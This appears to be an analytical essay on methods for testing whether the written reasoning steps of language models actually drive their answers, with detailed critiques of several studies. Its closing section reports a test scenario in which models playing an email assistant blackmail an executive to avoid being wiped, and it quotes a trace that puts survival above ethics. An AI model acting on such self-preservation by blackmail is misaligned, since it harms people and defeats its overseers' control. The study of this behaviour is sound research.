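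In the mathematical example, Claude Opus solves a problem about selling eggs in two steps, first finding that 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs remain and then that 9 × $2 = $18. Removing either step leaves the answer at $18, so the necessity rate is zero. The second step already contains the $18, and if it is removed, the model only has to multiply 9 by $2. We would see the same results if Claude had used both steps to reach its original answer. A much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered $32 when the subtraction was missing, presumably because it sold all 16 eggs. This shows that the smaller model could not fill in the missing step, but it doesn't tell us whether Claude used its own subtraction.

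Basu and Chakraborty also asked for answers with no reasoning, on 100 examples per model and task, and compared their accuracy with that of answers given after the full trace. This gives three modes.

- **Genuine:** the trace adds more than 20 points of accuracy, and more than 20% of the steps are singly necessary.
- **Scaffolding:** the trace adds more than 20 points, but no more than 20% of the steps are singly necessary.
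- **Decorative:** the trace adds no more than 20 points, and no more than 20% of the steps are singly necessary.

Kimi-K2.5 on GSM8K is the most striking case of scaffolding, in which the trace as a whole matters a great deal but almost no single step does. The trace adds 94 points, yet only about 1% of its steps are necessary by themselves.

The size of the gain is doubtful, though. Kimi scored 95.6% with a trace, so it must have scored about 2% without one, which is remarkably low for a large model on grade-school arithmetic. Given the question and just one sentence of its trace, it recovered its original answer 91% of the time. Some of those sentences surely contained the answer. But traces usually also have sentences that restate the problem or set up a calculation, and it would be odd if nearly all of them were enough to turn almost certain failure into success. The direct prompt may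 have produced replies that Kimi did not finish or that the software could not read. The general point doesn't depend on this case, because Nikankin and colleagues could remove most steps even on problems that their models usually failed without a trace.

Basu and Chakraborty conclude more from scaffolding than their data support. They write that such explanations help the model answer correctly but do not describe how it reaches its answer. A trace that sets out the real calculation and then repeats the result would also fall into this mode. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved the egg problem in seven steps, and the last three only restate earlier ones. Because of those restatements, the calculation can be removed without changing the answer, whether or not the model relied on it. The decorative mode has a similar weakness, because accuracy does not reliably indicate whether a trace changed anything, as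 the LogiQA result showed.

### Two verdicts on DeepSeek-R1

The two deletion studies disagree on mathematics. Zhai and colleagues found no critical steps among 698 that DeepSeek-R1 wrote on GSM8K. Basu and Chakraborty report necessity rates of 91% to 93% for R1 models on the same problem set, and treat these rates as evidence of genuine reasoning.

| | Zhai and colleagues | Basu and Chakraborty |
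|---|---|---|
| Models | The full DeepSeek-R1 and a 7-billion-parameter distilled version | Distilled versions with 32 and 70 billion parameters |
| What counts as a step | A passage, with pieces under 12 words joined to the one before | A sentence of at least 15 characters |
| Which traces | Correct ones | Those with at least two steps |
| How the reader is asked | Thinking phase closed, answer box opened, at most 64 tokens | A new prompt containing the question and the remaining steps |
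| How software finds the answer | It reads the contents of the box | It takes the last number in the reply |
| What counts as a change | The answer is no longer correct | The answer differs from the original |
| Necessary steps on GSM8K | 0% (full R1) and 4.4% (7 billion) | 91% to 93% |

"R1" covers four different networks here: the full model and three distilled versions, which are smaller models that developers train on the larger one's output. But both teams tested distilled versions, and it would be strange for steps to be almost never necessary at 7 billion parameters, almost always necessary at 32 and 70 billion, and again never necessary in the full model.

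Differences in how the traces were divided can't explain the gap either. Zhai and colleagues removed larger pieces, which should do more damage, but they found less. They also used only correct traces, which may explain some of the gap, since wrong answers could be less stable than right ones.

The prompt is the more likely explanation. Zhai and colleagues left the model room for little more than the answer. Basu and Chakraborty presented the remaining steps in a new request, and the wording of their published templates doesn't stop a reasoning model from starting another long trace. If the model finishes that trace, it will probably reach its old answer, and the removed step will look unnecessary. If it reaches the reply's length limit first, the last number in the reply may be an intermediate figure. The software would then record a changed answer and count the step as necessary.

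Comparing Basu and Chakraborty's three tests may show signs of this. The table restates their rates as the share of answers that stayed the same.

| Model and task | One step deleted | Only one step shown | All steps shown, in random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, GSM8K | 95% | 89% | 98% |
| Small models (average), GSM8K | 45% | 14% | not given |
| MiniMax-M2.5, SST-2 | 63% | 61% | 62% |
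| MiniMax-M2.5, GSM8K | 72% | 71% | 73% |
| Nemotron-Ultra, GSM8K | 11% | 11% | 9% |

If the missing text causes the changes, removing one step should change the answer less often than removing all but one. This holds for the small models, but MiniMax and Nemotron show no difference, even though MiniMax wrote about twelve steps per problem on GSM8K. Nemotron changed its answer in 91% of trials even when all the steps were kept and only their order changed. Order can matter in arithmetic, but it should hardly matter when a model lists reasons for thinking a review is positive. Shuffling still changed MiniMax's verdict in 38% of those trials. Something other than the missing step seems to account for most of these changes.

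The distilled R1 model shows the same pattern. Basu and Chakraborty combine their rates into a single score, necessity × (1 − sufficiency). On GSM8K, R1 scores 0.86 with 91% necessity, which implies a sufficiency rate of roughly 5%. The answer therefore stayed the same about 9% of the time when one step was removed and about 5% of the time when only one step was shown. OpenAI's o4-mini has an even stranger result on sentiment, where 88% necessity and a score of 0.87 imply that showing one step restored the original verdict only about 1% of the time. Guessing between the two possible verdicts would match the original far more often, so most of these replies probably contained no verdict that the software could read.

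Basu and Chakraborty found an error of this kind in their own software for the news task, which at first picked out the wrong words from Claude's replies. Correcting it raised accuracy from 27% to 86% and lowered the necessity rate from 73% to 3.5%. The error alone had made the model appear to need most of its steps, when almost none were singly necessary.

This also casts doubt on their claim that reinforcement learning for reasoning is the strongest predictor of step dependence. They base it on R1 and o4-mini scoring high where general-purpose models score low, but the two groups may differ mainly in how they respond to the new prompt. Grok-4's reasoning version complicates that explanation, because it also thinks before it answers and had a necessity rate of only 1.4% on sentiment, though it may have had room to finish its replies. To settle this, someone could give the same model the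 same traces under both prompts and include a control with nothing deleted, which would show how often the prompt alone changes the answer.

So the 91% figure is probably too high, and the 0% figure comes from a test that a model can pass by copying. Neither reveals much about whether R1 used its steps.

### The argument from a thousand routes

Basu and Chakraborty anticipate the objection that a model might have several independent routes to an answer, so that removing a step from one leaves the others intact. They argue that if there are k routes, each sufficient on its own, removing one step can disrupt at most 1/k of them, so the necessity rate N should be at most 1/k. N is 0.1% for GPT-5.4 on sentiment, from which they infer at least 1,000 independent routes. That many routes is implausible for a choice between positive and negative, so they reject redundancy as an explanation.

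If N ≤ 1/k, then k ≤ 1/N, so N = 0.001 means there are at most 1,000 routes. Basu and Chakraborty state this upper limit correctly in general form, but treat it as a lower limit when they insert the figure for GPT-5.4. Even two routes satisfy the condition, because 0.001 is less than ½.

A second mistake in the premise is treating the share of routes that a deletion disrupts as the chance that the answer changes. If either of two routes is enough to reach the answer, a deletion that breaks only one disrupts half the routes but never changes the answer.

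The correct relation is simple to write down. Let each route be a set of steps that together suffice for the answer, and call these sets R₁ to Rₖ. After the deletion of a step, the answer survives if at least one route did not include that step. A step is therefore singly necessary only if it belongs to every route. In a trace of n steps,

N = |R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₖ| / n,

where the numerator is the number of steps that all the routes share. If two routes have no step in common, N is zero, and adding a third or a thousandth route changes nothing.

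The 17 × 24 trace has two routes to 408, {A} and {B}. They share no steps, so the necessity rate is 0 out of 3. Under Basu and Chakraborty's reading, a rate of zero would require infinitely many routes.

The formula also shows why a higher rate doesn't measure the number of routes. They take MiniMax's 37% rate on sentiment to imply about three routes, but three separate routes would give a rate of zero. A rate of 37% could come from routes that share many steps, from a mixture of traces in which some have a single route and others have more, or from errors by the reader.

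The network may also be able to answer from the question alone. In that case one route contains no written steps, so no step is common to all the routes and N is zero whatever the model wrote. This is quite plausible for a review that reads "very, very slow", and GPT-5.4's comments on the tone may well have had no effect on its answer. But the low necessity rate is not evidence for this over the alternatives, because it would be just as low if the model had relied on two of its written comments and either would have been enough.

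Basu and Chakraborty accept that two independent routes to the answer would make necessity misleading, but they expect the sufficiency test to help. They argue that if each step alone recovers the answer, the model isn't combining information across steps. That may be true, but a model can use a step without combining it with others. Steps A and B each suffice for 408, and the model may have used both. Redundant steps produce high sufficiency and low necessity, but idle steps can too, because the prompts for both tests include the original question. A model given the review and one irrelevant sentence will still return the verdict, so the sentence will count as sufficient.

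The same limitation appears in their more formal treatment. They define a step as informationally necessary if it carries information about the answer beyond what the question and all the other steps provide. If two steps state the same result, neither meets this definition, because each repeats the other. They also prove that the necessity rate equals the average causal effect of removing one step while keeping the others, if the model always gives the same answer to the same text and treats the shortened trace as genuine. This effect captures dependence, in Hall's sense, but misses production wherever a backup exists. To find the backup, an experimenter has to disturb other steps as well, as a measure called the True Thinking Score does.

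Treating redundant steps as if they did no work could lead to training that discourages independent checks. Basu and Chakraborty propose to train models by dropping a random step and giving a reward if the answer changes, though they have tried this only on a small model with 200 problems. Under such a rule, a model that solves a problem once and stops would get more reward than one that checks its answer by solving the problem a second way, because the check makes other steps removable.

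## Checking whether other written steps do the same work

The 17 × 24 trace stops producing 408 only if steps A and B are both removed. An experimenter who suspects that two steps do the same work therefore has to disturb both in one trial, or test combinations of steps if it isn't known which ones overlap.

Nikankin and colleagues report that intervening on a single step often had no measurable effect, so they removed steps in groups. They also preferred deleting steps to rewriting them. Rewriting many steps at once takes a capable model, and if the answer then changes, something in the new text may be the cause.

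A trace of n steps has 2ⁿ possible selections of steps. The example has only 8 selections, but a trace of 62 steps, the highest average length that Zhai and colleagues found on MATH-500, has more than four million trillion. Every practical method tests a tiny share of these selections, and its results depend on which ones it tests.

### Corrupting a step and everything before it

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, test each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the earlier steps corrupted. They combine the results in a True Thinking Score (TTS), which is meant to cover two ways in which a step can contribute:

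- In an "and" case, the answer depends on the step and the earlier steps together.
- In an "or" case, the step or the earlier steps would be enough.

Zhao and colleagues give the example of a geometry problem about the distance between two centres of a triangle. If one step computes the two radii and the next puts them into Euler's formula, the model needs both steps. If one step uses the formula and another works out the same distance from coordinates, the model needs only one of them. Corrupting one step at a time detects only the first case, because in the second the model can still use the other step. Zhao and colleagues argue that earlier tests therefore mislabelled some genuine reasoning as unfaithful.

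To corrupt a step, they shift each number in it by 1, 2 or 3 in either direction, so "340 + 68 = 408" might become "341 + 66 = 410". If the step under test contains no numbers, they delete it instead. They then cut the trace off straight after the step, add the words "The final result is", and record the probability of the answer that the model gives after its full trace. The score is

TTS = ½(|S₁(1) − S₀(1)| + |S₁(0) − S₀(0)|),

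where S is the recorded probability. The subscript is 1 if the step is intact and 0 if it is corrupted. The number in brackets is 1 if the earlier steps are intact and 0 if they are corrupted.

The necessity test, |S₁(1) − S₀(1)|, measures how much corrupting the step changes the probability when the earlier steps are sound. The sufficiency test, |S₁(0) − S₀(0)|, measures how much a sound step changes the probability when the earlier steps are wrong. Both tests use absolute values, so a step that pushes the model away from its eventual answer also counts as having an effect. The score runs from 0 to 1.

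The team scored three small reasoning models: Nemotron-1.5B and versions of Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The problems came from two American mathematics competitions (AMC and the harder AIME), the MATH set and CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions. Shifting numbers is of little use on everyday questions, so GPT-5 wrote the corrupted versions for CommonsenseQA. In one, train stations rather than bookstores sell books and periodicals.

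Most steps scored close to zero. For the Qwen model on AIME, the mean score was about 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3 and 2.3% above 0.7. Zhao and colleagues call low-scoring steps "decorative" and conclude that models often write down reasoning that they do not carry out internally.

### What the score rewards

The score's two halves detect both kinds of contribution, but averaging them has an awkward result. The table gives the probability of the original answer in four idealised cases.

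| How the answer depends on the step | S₁(1) | S₀(1) | S₁(0) | S₀(0) | TTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs the step and the earlier steps ("and") | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Needs the step or the earlier steps ("or") | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Follows the step, whatever the earlier steps say | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Follows the earlier steps, whatever the step says | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A pure "and" step and a pure "or" step both score 0.5, so the 0.7 threshold excludes a perfect example of each kind of step the score is supposed to find. A step passes only if it has a sizeable effect in both tests, which happens when the answer follows that step almost regardless of the others. The 6.4% figure is a fairer estimate than 2.3%, the only one of the two in the paper's abstract.

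The score is also biased toward whichever derivation the model wrote first. In the 17 × 24 trace, step A has no earlier steps, so there is no context to corrupt and the two tests are identical. If the model can't do the multiplication internally and copies whatever product it finds, A scores 1. Step B is an equally complete derivation, but its context includes A, so B scores 0.5 if the model can take 408 from whichever step is intact.

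Even that score for B depends on an assumption about how the model handles contradictions. Corrupted A stays in the trace, so the trace contains one product in A and a different one in B, and the model has to use one of them. If it always uses the later figure, B scores 1. If it always uses the earlier figure, B scores 0, the same as an idle step. If it picks between them at random, each half of the score is ½ and B again gets 0.5. The trace, including the arithmetic in B, is the same in all three cases. A score of 0 for B could therefore result from trumping, so it wouldn't show that the model ignored B in the original run.

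A more serious problem is that the test cuts off everything after the step. An early step can be indispensable to a long calculation and still have no immediate effect on the probability of the final answer, because most of the calculation has yet to be written. In Zhai and colleagues' problem about number bases, for example, the model needed all 45 steps of its trace. At every stopping point before the last step, the probability of the correct answer would presumably be low whether or not the latest step was corrupted, so 44 steps would score near zero and only the last could score highly. Even though every step was needed, at most 2.2% of them could score highly, which is close to the 2.3% that Zhao and colleagues found on AIME.

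This shows that a low share of high scores is compatible with traces in which every step mattered, though the AIME traces may still have had wasted steps. The paper's "and" case covers a step that works jointly with earlier steps, but not one that works jointly with later ones. This may also partly explain why later steps scored higher on average.

The omission matters for the oversight argument. Zhao and colleagues found much the same distribution on AIME as on easier problems, and they take this to challenge the view that harder problems make models reason more faithfully. But harder problems tend to need longer chains of dependent steps, and the early steps in such a chain will score near zero even if the model relies on them completely. Zhao and colleagues call their method approximate and say it may miss some causal pathways, so their conclusion that most steps may be decorative needs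 the same caution.

### Self-checks that the model seems to ignore

Some of the near-zero steps come from passages where the model checks its own work, often beginning with "Wait". About 12% of the Qwen model's checking steps scored below 0.005, as did 21% of Nemotron's.

In one example, the model calculates the side of an octagon as 10√2 − 10 ≈ 4.142 inches and answers 4.14. It then writes "Wait", computes 10√2 − 10 to more decimal places, and gets 4.14 again. Every step of this check scores below 0.005. Zhao and colleagues report that corrupting the steps before such checks could always turn the model's correct answer into a wrong one, even though an intact check may contain enough information to correct the error.

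That is good evidence that these checks fail to correct the errors the experimenters introduced, but it may not show that checks have no effect more often than other steps. On AIME, the steps above 0.3 account for nearly all of the mean score of 0.03, so the other 93.6% of steps must average well below 0.01. Near-zero scores are therefore common among steps of every kind, and 12% might even be a low share. A check can also matter because it would catch a mistake if there were one, which an experiment on a correct run will easily miss.

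Zhao and colleagues then tried to make the models use steps they had ignored. They averaged the activations at the end of steps that scored at least 0.9, did the same for steps that scored zero, and took the difference. Adding this difference to the activations of a step, a technique called steering, should make the model rely on the step more. Subtracting it should make the model rely on the step less. They ran three tests:

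- **Following an ignored error.** The model had answered correctly despite a corrupted step. Steering towards that step made the Qwen model's answer wrong in 55% of AMC cases, against 4% for a random change of the same size.
- **Disregarding an error.** A corrupted step had misled the model. Steering away from it restored the Qwen model's correct answer in 56% of AMC cases, against 27% for a random change.
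- **Using an ignored check.** The model had followed corrupted earlier steps instead of a correct check. Steering towards the check restored the correct answer in about 51% of cases at best.

The results are uneven. The percentages for the first two tests come from whichever layer of the network worked best, which inflates the results for every method. When Nemotron had to disregard an error on AIME, steering succeeded 91% of the time, but a random change succeeded 77% of the time, so most of that success had little to do with the particular direction. The test with checks is more convincing, because damaging a model's activations at random should rarely produce the right answer.

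The steering results also give some support for disturbing several steps at once. When the steering direction was based on how much adding each step changed the answer's probability, with the earlier steps intact, steering made the Qwen model follow a previously ignored error in only 1.5% of AMC cases. In a separate MATH comparison, using the full score instead of only its necessity half raised the success rate from 10% to 38% in one steering test and from 42% to 63% in another.

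It is less clear what the direction represents. Zhao and colleagues call it "TrueThinking", but a step can score 0.9 only if it determines the answer almost regardless of what comes before. All three tests also present a correct figure and a wrong one. The direction may therefore control which of two conflicting figures the model uses, and there is no such conflict when the figures agree.

### The smallest set of steps that keeps the answer

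Another approach is to find which sets of steps would have been enough to produce the answer. Chowdhury and Manocha (2026), in *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces*, define a minimal core as a smallest set of steps from which the model still gives its original answer. A trace can have more than one. If the model can't multiply internally, the 17 × 24 trace has two minimal cores, {A} and {B}, and C is in neither, which distinguishes it from the two derivations.

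The idea is close to the NESS test, which counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set. But NESS requires only that no element of the set can be dropped, whereas a minimal core must also contain as few steps as possible. Suppose the model splits A into two steps, "17 × 20 = 340" and "17 × 4 = 68", and can add the two numbers without writing the sum. The two steps are enough together but not separately, so both pass the NESS test. But {B} is smaller, so it becomes the only minimal core, and the longer derivation is excluded only because the model spread it over more sentences.

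Like the NESS test, minimal cores can include a backup that the model never used. Chowdhury and Manocha acknowledge this kind of limit by describing their aim as "behavioral rather than mechanistic", and they do not claim that deleting steps reveals the model's internal computation.

Finding a smallest core for certain would require testing every selection of steps, so the software uses a greedy search. It starts with the whole trace and tests the deletion of each step. Among the deletions that keep the answer, it makes the one that seems to do the least harm, then repeats the process on the shortened trace. It stops when no single step can be deleted without changing the answer. For T steps, this takes at most about T² checks instead of 2ᵀ, but the result may not be the smallest core, and the search finds only one core even if there are several.

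In the example, deleting any one of A, B or C at the start does no harm. The software settles ties by the steps' original order, so it would presumably delete A first. It could then delete C but not B, so it would return {B}. Step A would count as redundant elaboration, although it was where the model first worked out 408. If the model were even slightly less confident without A than without B, the result would be {A} instead. Whether a step appears in one greedy core is therefore weak evidence about which of two equivalent steps contributed.

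Nikankin and colleagues provide some evidence of how much the order of deletion matters. They ran a similar search on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and HARP, a set of hard mathematics problems, using three ways of deciding what to remove first. The core averaged 27% of the steps leading up to the answer when they used the model's internal signals, 29% when they chose at random, and 41% when another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged importance from the text. They also limited the search to the shortest opening part of the trace that supported the answer, partly to avoid analysing several sufficient routes at once. This limit discards later derivations such as B without testing them.

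### How much could the search remove?

Chowdhury and Manocha searched traces from two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, Qwen3-32B and GPT-5 on six problem sets. The traces were short, averaging ten steps. The search removed 46% of the steps, and the rest gave the original answer in 86% of cases.

| Model and problems | Steps before | Steps after | Removed | Original answer kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
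| GPT-5, GSM8K | 9.8 | 3.8 | 61% | 96% |
| GPT-5, AIME 2024 | 11.4 | 6.0 | 47% | 85% |
| R1-Distill-7B, GSM8K | 8.9 | 4.4 | 51% | 90% |
| R1-Distill-7B, AIME 2024 | 10.2 | 6.7 | 34% | 77% |

When the team removed about 40% of the steps, the model kept its answer 84% of the time on average if a greedy search chose the steps, compared with 57% if they were chosen at random. When the model's probabilities for the possible answers also had to stay close to their original values, the share of steps that could be removed fell from 46% to 39% or 34%, depending on the tolerance.

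The 86% figure is puzzling, however, because the search can delete a step only if the answer stays the same, so the final core should keep the answer every time. If it fails in one case out of seven, the model's answers probably varied between readings of the same text. The search may therefore have deleted some necessary steps and kept some unnecessary ones by chance.

One of the published examples also raises doubt about whether the search followed its stated rule. The problem gives a + b = 10 and ab = 21 and asks for a² + b². The model expands (a + b)², gets 100 − 42 = 58 in step 4, then finds that the two numbers are 3 and 7 and confirms in step 6 that 9 + 49 = 58. The published core contains three of the six steps. But steps 4 and 6 each state 58, and a model that can copy a number should need only one of them, so a search that followed the rule would not have stopped at three.

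The same question arises for the averages. Zhai and colleagues' readers could nearly always recover the answer from the last few steps of a trace. If Chowdhury and Manocha's traces also ended by stating the result, their typical core should have one step, not five. Perhaps their readers were worse at copying, or the software counted the closing statement as the answer, not as a step. Either way, the size of a core depends heavily on how the experimenter handles statements of the answer, which Nikankin and colleagues removed before they began.

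Chowdhury and Manocha also scored each step by how much deleting it alone reduced the model's confidence in its answer. The three highest-scoring steps accounted for 65% of the total. Chowdhury and Manocha point out that duplicate steps can each score low, and they describe the score as a measure of "unique marginal support". The 65% figure therefore shows how concentrated this unique support is, but gives little information about how many steps contributed.

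They also tested whether a second model could reach the same answer from the first model's core. On average, the second model gave the original answer 85% of the time from the core, 88% from the full trace and 64% from a random selection of the same length. So the cores contain the information that a reader needs, but this would be true even if the model that wrote the text had reached its answer some other way.

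### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

A greedy search has to choose between A and B. Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a joint payoff among the players of a game, allow them to share the credit. Imagine adding the steps to an empty trace one at a time, and crediting each with the change it makes to the probability of the answer. A step's Shapley value is its average credit over all the orders in which one could add the steps. In symbols,

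φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every selection S that leaves out step i, and v(S) is the probability of the answer when the model reads only the steps in S.

For the 17 × 24 trace, v is 1 if the selection includes A or B and 0 otherwise.

| Order of adding steps | Step that brings in 408 |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | A |
| A, C, B | A |
| B, A, C | B |
| B, C, A | B |
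| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | B |

A and B each get the credit in three of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of ½, and C has a value of 0. Ten separate derivations would get one tenth each, the same as under Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility. But if the model needs two steps together, each step has a responsibility of 1, while its Shapley value is still ½ because whichever step comes second gets the credit. Like a TTS of 0.5, a Shapley value of ½ doesn't show whether the answer needed both steps or either one would have been enough.

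An informal 2023 experiment with GPT-4 applied Shapley values to reasoning traces, but began with a simpler test. It changed one number in a correct GSM8K trace by up to 3, discarded the rest of the trace and had the model continue from there. GPT-4 still reached the correct answer in 68% of cases, compared with 33% for GPT-3.5. Even on problems that GPT-4 got wrong without a trace, it reached the correct answer 65% of the time after the change.

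One explanation is that GPT-4 corrected the altered number as a misprint and continued with the corrected value. Another is that it used several copies of the number. If a model takes the most common value among three copies, changing any one of them has almost no effect, even though the model may use all three. Shapley values would give each copy a third of the credit.

The experiment therefore blanked out numbers in different combinations and estimated how much each number in a trace depended on the earlier ones. This dependence was more spread out in more capable models, with an average entropy (a measure of spread) of 0.80 for an early GPT-3 model, 0.97 for GPT-3.5 and 1.13 for GPT-4. That corresponds to roughly two equally important sources per number for the GPT-3 model and three for GPT-4. But the comparison used a single example passage, and all three models are now several generations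 old, so it is best read as an early sign that testing one number at a time could miss dependence on several.

The orders in a Shapley calculation determine which steps are present and which are blank. The steps that are present can stay in their original places in the text, so nobody has to show the model a later step before an earlier one. This partly answers the objection that Shapley values average over every order while a reasoning trace has only one.

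The objection is stronger when applied to how the model wrote the trace. A came first, and B may have copied its last figure from A. The calculation still treats B's text as something that could exist without A, and gives B half the credit for a number it may not have produced independently. If we allow only the order in which the model wrote the steps, A gets a value of 1 and B gets 0. But B then gets no credit even if the model used both derivations, so neither choice is right for every trace.

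### Cheaper estimates

Computing exact Shapley values requires testing every selection of steps, which is impractical for long traces. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, present AttriCoT, a method that needs less computation. It represents the parts of a trace in a structural causal model, a set of equations of the kind that Halpern and Pearl use, and estimates how strongly each part affects the probability of the later ones. The number of language model runs it needs grows only in proportion to the number of parts. In tests on five datasets and four reasoning models, its attributions matched the models' behaviour better than those of the comparison methods.

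Including the links between steps is an advantage, because an influence of A on the text of B could then appear in the results. But with so few runs, the method can't observe every combination of deletions. Its ability to detect that A and B are alternatives must therefore depend partly on the form of the equations, which the experimenter chooses.

The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) sounds as if it should solve the problem, but it doesn't cover redundant steps well. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* defines it as the probability that the answer is correct with the original step and incorrect with an alternative in its place, after a model has rewritten the rest of the trace. If the original trace gives the correct answer, PNS reduces to

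PNS ≈ 1 − (average score of the rewritten traces),

where another model scores each rewritten trace on whether it is sound. The procedure drops steps whose PNS falls below a threshold.

The method shortened traces well on easy problems. On GSM8K, one version cut traces from 8.1 steps to 2.0 on average, and accuracy rose from 90% to 97%. On AIME, it cut them only from 12.5 steps to 12.3.

PNS is less informative about redundancy than its name suggests. Its sufficiency part applies to the trace as a whole, and the test of each step leaves the earlier steps unchanged. Zhao and colleagues point out that PNS therefore has the same limitation as other necessity tests. With A intact, replacing B changes nothing, so B's PNS is about zero. Replacing A may also change nothing, because the model can write another derivation when it continues. PNS is useful for deciding what to cut, but a low value doesn't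 show whether a step is idle or has a substitute.

### When the model needs none of the steps

These examples all assume that the model can't multiply 17 by 24 internally. Suppose instead that it can, and that it answers 408 whichever steps it is given, even if it is given none. The smallest sufficient set is then empty, so A and B no longer belong to a minimal core. Chowdhury and Manocha allow for an empty core but treat it as a degenerate case and leave it out of some of their comparisons. The Shapley values are also all zero, because adding a step never changes the answer.

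Shapley values always add up to the difference between the model's performance with the whole trace and its performance with none of it. If the model gives 408 with probability 0.8 unaided and with certainty after reading derivation A or B, the values add up to 0.2, and each derivation gets 0.1. Each would get 0.1 whether the model had worked out 408 internally in the original run or copied it from A.

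The True Thinking Score (TTS) can be high for a step the model doesn't need, because it is measured by adding false information instead of removing information. A model that can compute 408 may still copy 410 from a corrupted version of step A. A would then have a TTS of 1 and a Shapley value of 0, for the same model and the same trace. The TTS shows that the model will use the value written in A, even though it could have managed without A, as the Shapley value shows.

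## Checking whether the model writes the removed step again

After deleting step A from the 17 × 24 trace, an experimenter can either keep steps B and C and force an answer, or discard everything after the gap and let the model continue writing. The model can reach 408 in both cases, but in different ways.

### Keeping the later text or replacing it

Removing a step but keeping the reasoning after it also keeps anything the model copied from that step. If the model instead continues from the gap, that influence disappears, but the model may repeat the calculation. As in early preemption, the repeated calculation is a backup cause that operates only because the original is gone. The answer can therefore stay the same even if it originally came entirely from the removed step.

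The text that remains can carry a lot of influence from something that has been removed. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, gave a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They chose 40 questions on which the hint worked, and for each one a trace that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Then they removed the hint from the prompt, kept the trace up to a given sentence, and had the model finish it 100 times. The more of the trace they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often with a hint, and no deletion test can detect this kind of influence, because it affects what the model leaves out.

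### Resampling, step by step

The alternative is to have the model write the rest of the trace again many times, because a single continuation is only one sample of what it might write. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) measures the importance of a sentence S as follows.

1. Cut the trace just before S and let the model continue to a final answer 100 times. Each continuation starts with some replacement sentence T.
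2. Cut the trace just after S and do the same.
3. From the first batch, keep only the continuations in which T differs in meaning from S.
4. Compare the final answers in the two batches.

For the third step, they use an embedding model, which turns sentences into lists of numbers so that software can score how similar they are. T counts as different if the score is below 0.8. For the fourth, they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

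importance(S) = D_KL[ p(answer | T differs from S) ‖ p(answer | S) ].

The 0.8 threshold is the median similarity between removed sentences and their replacements. About half of all replacements therefore count as different, however close in meaning they are. Embeddings may also work poorly for arithmetic, because a sentence with one wrong digit can have almost the same embedding as the correct one.

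In their main experiments, Bogdan and colleagues used a 14-billion-parameter distilled R1 model and ten MATH problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, so that it could plausibly get each one right or wrong. They took one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem. The traces averaged 144 sentences, and they left out sentences that came after the model had settled on an answer.

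### Plans matter more than calculations

Planning sentences and expressions of uncertainty, including those where the model backtracks, had the largest effects. Sentences that recalled facts or did calculations had smaller effects. A distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern. When the team instead forced an answer before and after each sentence, calculations had the largest effects.

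One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that five digits at four bits each make 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, not 0110. As Bogdan and Macar describe in a shorter account of the work, the model changes course in sentence 13 by suggesting converting the number to decimal first. The chance of a correct answer had been falling since sentence 6, and sentence 13 raises it sharply. The model then works out that the number is 419,430, which takes 19 binary digits. Forced answering misses the importance of sentence 13 because the model has not yet done the conversion at that point. The True Thinking Score undervalues early steps for the same reason.

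The conversion also mattered, because the model got 19 from 419,430 and had to calculate that figure somewhere. The calculation scores low because the model nearly always carries it out once sentence 13 is in place. Bogdan and colleagues describe some computations as necessary for the answer but predetermined by earlier sentences. In Hall's terms, resampling finds the sentences the answer depends on but can miss those that produced it, so a low score is no reason to think a calculation contributed nothing.

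Bogdan and colleagues call a sentence overdetermined when the text before it almost forces the model to write it. Philosophers use the word for an effect that has several independent sufficient causes, which Bogdan and colleagues mention separately as a problem their analysis does not yet handle.

### Counting how often a sentence comes back

The filter in the third step applies only to the first replacement sentence. The model could write something else there and restate S five sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore introduce a measure called resilience. They resample from the position of S and search the new text for the sentence most similar to S. If the match is close enough, they resample again from that sentence's position. The resilience of S is the number of rounds in which its content returns before the model drops it.

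They also calculate a stricter form of importance, which they call counterfactual++. It uses only continuations in which nothing similar to S appears at any later point:

importance++(S) = D_KL[ p(answer | no later sentence resembles S) ‖ p(answer | S) ].

This comes close to the Halpern–Pearl test. If the original trace never restated S, then excluding restatements holds the backup at its actual value, just as the test holds fixed that Billy's rock did not hit. But Halpern and Pearl set the variable directly, while Macar and colleagues select continuations that happen to lack the restatement, and these may be unusual in other ways. Suppose the model restates the calculation in 95 of 100 continuations of the 17 × 24 trace. The other five may be the ones where it misread the question. If they end in wrong answers, A will appear important even though the misreading caused the errors.

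### Did self-preservation drive the blackmail?

Macar and colleagues applied these measures to a scenario that Aengus Lynch and colleagues devised to test whether models would act against their employers. The model plays Alex, an AI assistant that handles a company's email. It learns from the emails that an executive named Kyle will wipe it at 5pm, and that he is having an affair. Some models respond by threatening to expose him. Their traces often contain statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which look like the reason for the threat.

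The team took 20 traces that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models and resampled each sentence 100 times. A separate model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

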